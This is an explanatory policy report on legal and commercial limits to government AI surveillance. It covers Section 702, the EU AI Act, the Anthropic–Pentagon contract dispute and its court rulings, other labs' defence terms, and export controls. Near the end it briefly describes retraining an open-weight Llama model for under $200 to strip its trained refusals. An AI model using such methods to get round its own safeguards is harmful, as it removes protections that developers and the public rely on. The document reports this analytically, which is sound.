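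The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties tried to renew it before then. Himes expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would deny members a separate vote on warrants. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to achieving them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In early December the defence bill was still under negotiation, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*).

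### The case for and against a warrant rule

Intelligence officials argue that searching the messages should not require a second approval because the government has already collected them lawfully. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that adding one would be a mistake for threats as serious as terrorism and espionage. Officials also say a search is often most useful early in an investigation, before anyone has enough evidence for a warrant, and that many of the Americans they look up are possible victims, such as companies targeted by foreign hackers. Himes concedes in a fact sheet that the FBI had a poor record of compliance, but he credits the 2024 law with more than 50 reforms.

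Critics reply that the government collected the messages without a warrant because the target was a foreigner, and that this reason does not justify searching them for information about an American. They also distrust the official figures, which leave out searches that the FBI did not track. Goitein (2026) testified that the 2024 law lets the government demand help from a far wider range of American businesses than before.

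How much a warrant requirement would hinder agents depends on when it applies. The FBI used about 20 different search terms for Americans a day in 2025, so requiring a warrant for every term would mean many more applications than the surveillance court now handles. Some proposals would require a warrant only when a search has found messages and an agent wants to read them, with exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent. That would mean far fewer applications and would answer part of the officials' objection about victims, but it would not help an agent who has a promising lead and too little evidence for a warrant. None of the current proposals would protect the engineer in Turkey, because they cover only searches for Americans.

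### What restraint has depended on

Unauthorised disclosures did most to start reform. The burglary in Pennsylvania, the newspaper reports of 1974 and 2005, and Snowden's documents each exposed something that official oversight had missed or kept secret. The main exception is the FBI's improper searches, which came to light without a leak. Unauthorised disclosures are an unreliable safeguard because they depend on someone being willing to risk prison. They may also become rarer if AI takes over analysts' work.

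Courts have usually depended on disclosures too. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Judges have also been more willing to require procedures than to ban a type of surveillance, as the European ruling shows.

Statutes have had the most lasting effect, especially those with expiry dates. The deadlines of 2015, 2020 and 2026 forced supporters of surveillance to find a majority, and each time they failed to get a simple renewal. By contrast, much of the NSA's collection abroad rests on an executive order that Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, which has no expiry date and does not require approval from the surveillance court. Rules that the executive branch sets for itself are easier to undo. In 1976 the attorney general issued guidelines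 restricting FBI investigations of political groups, and his successors loosened them in 1983, 2002 and 2008.

Elections have restrained surveillance less than one might expect. Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years under eight presidents. Barack Obama criticised warrantless wiretapping as a candidate, but voted for the 2008 law and kept the bulk phone programme until after Snowden exposed it. The 2026 elections may have a larger effect because they came while the law was awaiting renewal.

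All these limits work less well if the government withholds information about how it uses its powers. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. The administration later missed a 13 September 2026 legal deadline to declassify the surveillance court's March opinion on search tools, and it has published none of the last four compliance reports it sent to Congress, according to Banner and Backbone. Congress can respond by refusing to renew the law, but the agencies have kept collecting data since it lapsed.

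## Limits on government use of AI for surveillance

Most surveillance law restricts how a government obtains data but leaves officials fairly free to analyse what they already hold. Newer limits apply to the AI itself. Legislators can ban particular uses, developers can prohibit them in their contracts, and countries can stop their companies from exporting chips or surveillance software. Open-weight models make all of these limits harder to enforce, because their developers publish the trained model as a file that anyone can download and run without the developer knowing.

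### The European ban on live facial recognition

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists prohibited uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using live remote biometric identification in public places. This mostly means software that compares people's faces with a watch list as they walk past a camera. The ban does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face, because that software checks only whether a person is who they claim to be.

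The ban has exceptions that let police use the technology to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. Police may also use it to look for suspects in 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law to permit them.

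Suppose police in such a country want to find a known armed robber at a railway station. They must assess the effect on people's rights, register the system in an EU database, and get approval from a court or an independent authority for a particular time and place. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the court refuses they must stop and delete the results. An officer can't arrest someone based only on the software's output. Afterwards the police must notify two regulators. The cameras still scan everyone who passes, so the search for one robber collects data in bulk from thousands of travellers.

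The Moscow metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin after a one-man protest. Article 5 of the EU AI Act would not let police run a live search for someone like him, because his offence led only to a fine. The rules for searching recordings hours later are looser and take effect later than the ban. Article 5 also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. This last ban does not cover software that combines a profile with facts about a specific crime.

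Hungary tested the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed events such as Budapest Pride and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, who could be fined about €500. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke Article 5 of the Act, since attending a march is not a serious crime. The dispute was partly over whether police who match photographs soon after an event are using a "live" system. By most estimates, more than 100,000 people still marched in June. The police later said they would not pursue those who had attended, a decision that may have owed more to the size of the crowd than to the AI Act.

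The Act has a much larger gap for national security. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors. If an intelligence service searched the same station's cameras for a suspected spy, Article 5 would not require it to ask a court or tell a regulator. The Act would apply again if police used the system to catch shoplifters. The EU's highest court held in a 2020 case on phone and internet data that a government cannot escape all EU law just by invoking national security, but a challenger would first have to learn that the system existed.

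### The Council of Europe's convention and American rules

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed. Governments that ratify it must make sure AI used by public authorities respects human rights, privacy and democratic processes, and that people can complain when it does not. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban, but they do not have to impose one.

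The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it when protecting their national security interests, although they must still respect international human rights law. Governments report to one another on how they carry out the convention. It has no court of its own, so a citizen who objected to AI surveillance would still have to go to a national court or the European Court of Human Rights.

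The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The main rules for civilian agencies come from a White House budget office memo of April 2025. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, keep a person overseeing it and offer some way to appeal. Using AI to identify people by their faces in public places counts as high-impact. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and the memo exempts national security systems. It replaced a memo the Biden administration had issued a year earlier, which shows how easily a president can rewrite such rules.

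Biden's 2024 framework for national security agencies banned a few uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The framework was executive policy, so a later president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

A statute would be harder to undo, but the relevant proposals have made little progress. Since 2020, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using facial recognition without specific authorisation from Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, proposed in March 2026, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Without such a law, the Pentagon and one of its suppliers argued over the same prohibition in a contract.

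### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but the terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these exclusions as a security problem at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

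In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to allow its use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, then exchanged draft contract language for three months. The Pentagon already had access to Claude, so Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from their emails that the two sides were arguing over whether an AI company may bar the military from particular uses. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

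Commercial data was reportedly the hardest point to settle. In a staff memo that The Information published, Amodei said the Pentagon had offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said the phrase exactly matched the use that worried Anthropic most. This is one side's account, but it fits earlier press reports that Anthropic had refused to analyse such data on Americans. It also explains why the word "lawful" did not reassure the company. The courts have not settled whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location records, so a promise to obey the law might permit this kind of analysis.

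Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a *supply-chain risk*, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that the company was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable.

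Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal paperwork on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

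### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces | Section 4713 of the code governing public contracts |
| First ruling | March: judge suspends Trump's and Hegseth's orders | April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
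| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Further review | By August, an appeal against the March order was on hold until the Washington court ruled | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to boycott it. Lin was unconvinced by the claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude. The government had first warned that the company could switch the model off during an operation, but dropped that claim when the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

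Judge Lin did not give Anthropic's exclusions any legal force. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier because it dislikes the exclusions, as long as it does so lawfully. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) notes that she also left open whether a company's decision about how customers may use its technology is protected speech. Nobody had asked her to decide whether analysing bulk data on Americans would be legal.

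The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the second law does not require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and might use this to block work that the Pentagon considers necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later fixed the problem.

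Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while her two colleagues stressed how unpredictable AI is (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major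 cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but civilian agencies may still use it. In June, before the September ruling, Michael said the Pentagon had already completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, with little disruption, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

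The September ruling could affect AI developers other than Anthropic. A contract that forbids surveillance relies on the customer's honesty, whereas a model trained to refuse can block a request even if no one at the developer sees it. The ruling treats that ability as a reason to exclude the supplier, so developers who want military contracts have a reason to train models that refuse less.

### Who should decide what is allowed

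The government's main argument is about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but the public cannot vote out Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could phone the company to ask for an exception if they needed one. That would be a strange way to run a military operation, even if the company almost always agreed.

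However, a supplier that refuses one kind of work has a veto only if the customer cannot use another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the Pentagon found several. The argument that the company had a veto is stronger for the months of transition, when officers depended on a model they could not replace immediately.

Anthropic argues that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. It also says it knows its own model's weaknesses. In emails that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed, the company warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions, but claims the right to decide what it will sell. However, Amodei chose to keep the exclusions, and a later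 chief executive could just as freely give them up. The company had already dropped most of its other restrictions to keep the contract.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court. Guariglia, who writes for the group, argues that the government should not penalise companies for refusing to conduct mass surveillance. But EFF had warned in March that privacy should not depend on decisions by a few powerful people, whether they run companies or government departments. It wants Congress to write the limits into law.

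EFF's position answers the accountability argument best, because members of Congress are elected too. In practice, the executive branch's own lawyers often decide what counts as "all lawful purposes," sometimes in secret, so the phrase defers to Congress less than it seems to. The weakness of EFF's position is that Congress can be slow to act. It has failed for years to settle whether agencies may buy Americans' data, and in the meantime a company's refusal may be the only specific limit.

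### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. It published parts of the contract and revised them a few days later, after heavy criticism. Google's terms are known only from press reports about a deal in April 2026, and the terms for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are known only from reports in February.

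| Company | Permitted use | Limit on domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | The model "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported |

OpenAI's revised terms seem close to what Anthropic wanted, since they mention commercially acquired data. OpenAI also runs the model on its own cloud service, keeps its safety filters on and has security-cleared employees involved, so it has a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further agreement before using the service.

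The scope of OpenAI's clause depends largely on the word "intentional". Officials already call the collection of Americans' replies to Section 702 targets incidental, and an agency could say the same about using a model to read them. The clause also refers to existing law, so it may forbid nothing that the law allows. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just won business his own company was losing.

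Google's reported terms are weaker. They describe what the model is for but give Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

Competition between suppliers made Anthropic's refusal less effective. The Pentagon could turn to companies with looser terms, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for civilian agencies, proposed in March to require a similar licence allowing use for any lawful government purpose. If every supplier had insisted on the same exclusion, the Pentagon would have had to accept it, build its own model or use an open-weight one.

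### Export controls on chips and surveillance tools

Trade controls limit what other governments can buy but do not restrict the exporter's own agencies. The United States has limited sales of police equipment to China since the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. In 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List because of repression in Xinjiang. American companies generally may not sell controlled technology to foreign buyers on the list without a licence. Twenty of the 28 were police and government bodies, and the others included the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition company SenseTime.

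Since October 2022 the department has also required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. The chip rules are meant mainly to limit China's military power and its progress in AI, but their supporters expect them to slow repression as well.

European rules concentrate on surveillance products. Since 2021, an EU exporter of cyber-surveillance tools has had to notify its government if it knows a buyer intends to use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations, even if the tools are not on a control list. The government then decides whether the sale needs a licence. This rule covers products that officials have not thought of yet, but it depends on what exporters know about their customers, and a company that profits from a sale has little incentive to find out more.

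The case for these controls starts from evidence that police have relied on foreign technology. The New York Times reported in 2020 that a computing centre in Ürümqi that analysed police video ran on Intel and Nvidia chips. Chip shortages can also slow the companies that supply Chinese police with language models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

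Controls on a specialised seller can be more direct. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus spyware takes over phones, to its export blacklist. Later that month the ratings agency Moody's warned that NSO was at growing risk of default. But the company was already heavily in debt, and its government customers could look for other spyware.

A listing may achieve little against a company with a large home market. Hikvision's revenue, for example, grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to more than 92 billion in 2024. Its profits fell in some of those years, and it might have grown faster without the restrictions, but the listing did not stop it from making cameras. China is also the largest exporter of facial-recognition AI in the data that Beraja and colleagues collected, so autocrats can often buy from Chinese companies when American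 ones refuse to sell to them.

Surveillance is also hard to limit with chip controls because it needs far fewer chips than training a leading model. In the earlier example of reading everyone's words, a country of 100 million people produced 1.3 trillion tokens a day. A chip that processes 5,000 tokens a second can process 432 million a day, so about 3,000 chips could process everything once. With chips a tenth as fast, the government would need 30,000. Leading developers train models on 100,000 chips or more. Controls strict enough to delay the best Chinese models by a year or two could still leave the police with more than enough chips to run older ones.

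Export controls also last only as long as the exporting government wants them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. His administration had earlier treated chips of that power as too dangerous to export, and it could change the policy without a vote in Congress.

### Who can remove each limit and who would notice a breach

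The limits differ a good deal in how someone could get around them.

| Limit | Who can remove or avoid it | Who could notice a breach | Do open-weight models bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live identification | EU legislators can change it, and national governments can invoke national security | Courts and regulators, except in national security work | No, because it covers any software |
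| US rules for civilian agencies | The president can rewrite them, and an agency can waive them | Mainly the agency itself | No |
| Contract terms | The company can drop them, or the customer can switch supplier | The customer, and the developer if it runs the service | Yes |
| Refusals trained into a model | The developer, or anyone who can retrain the model | The user sees the refusal, but the developer may not | Yes |
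| Export controls | The exporting government | Customs officials and exporters, but rarely after delivery | Partly, because running a model still takes chips |

Anthropic's contract gave it especially little ability to detect violations. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but only on the government's side. The company could not see the scores or the requests, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. If an analyst had used Claude to profile Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper. OpenAI's cloud arrangement should make detection easier, but it also means a private company handles more information about secret government work, which is one reason a government might refuse such an arrangement.

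Open-weight developers can also attach terms to their models, but they have even less hope of enforcing them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on one of them. Soon afterwards, Meta gave American defence agencies permission to use Llama. People who have a model's file can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a Llama model to answer most of the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse.

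Trade controls also do little to stop the spread of published models, because anyone can download them. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the most powerful closed models but exempted models with public weights. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but that gives little protection against surveillance, because a less capable model can do most of the screening.

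A legal ban applies no matter which model an agency runs or who supplied it. But if an agency runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no company has a record of the agency's queries, so enforcement depends on inspectors who can demand its logs. European police must report their live searches to a regulator, which gives inspectors a record to start from. Neither the AI Act nor the American memo requires intelligence agencies to keep such a record for inspectors.
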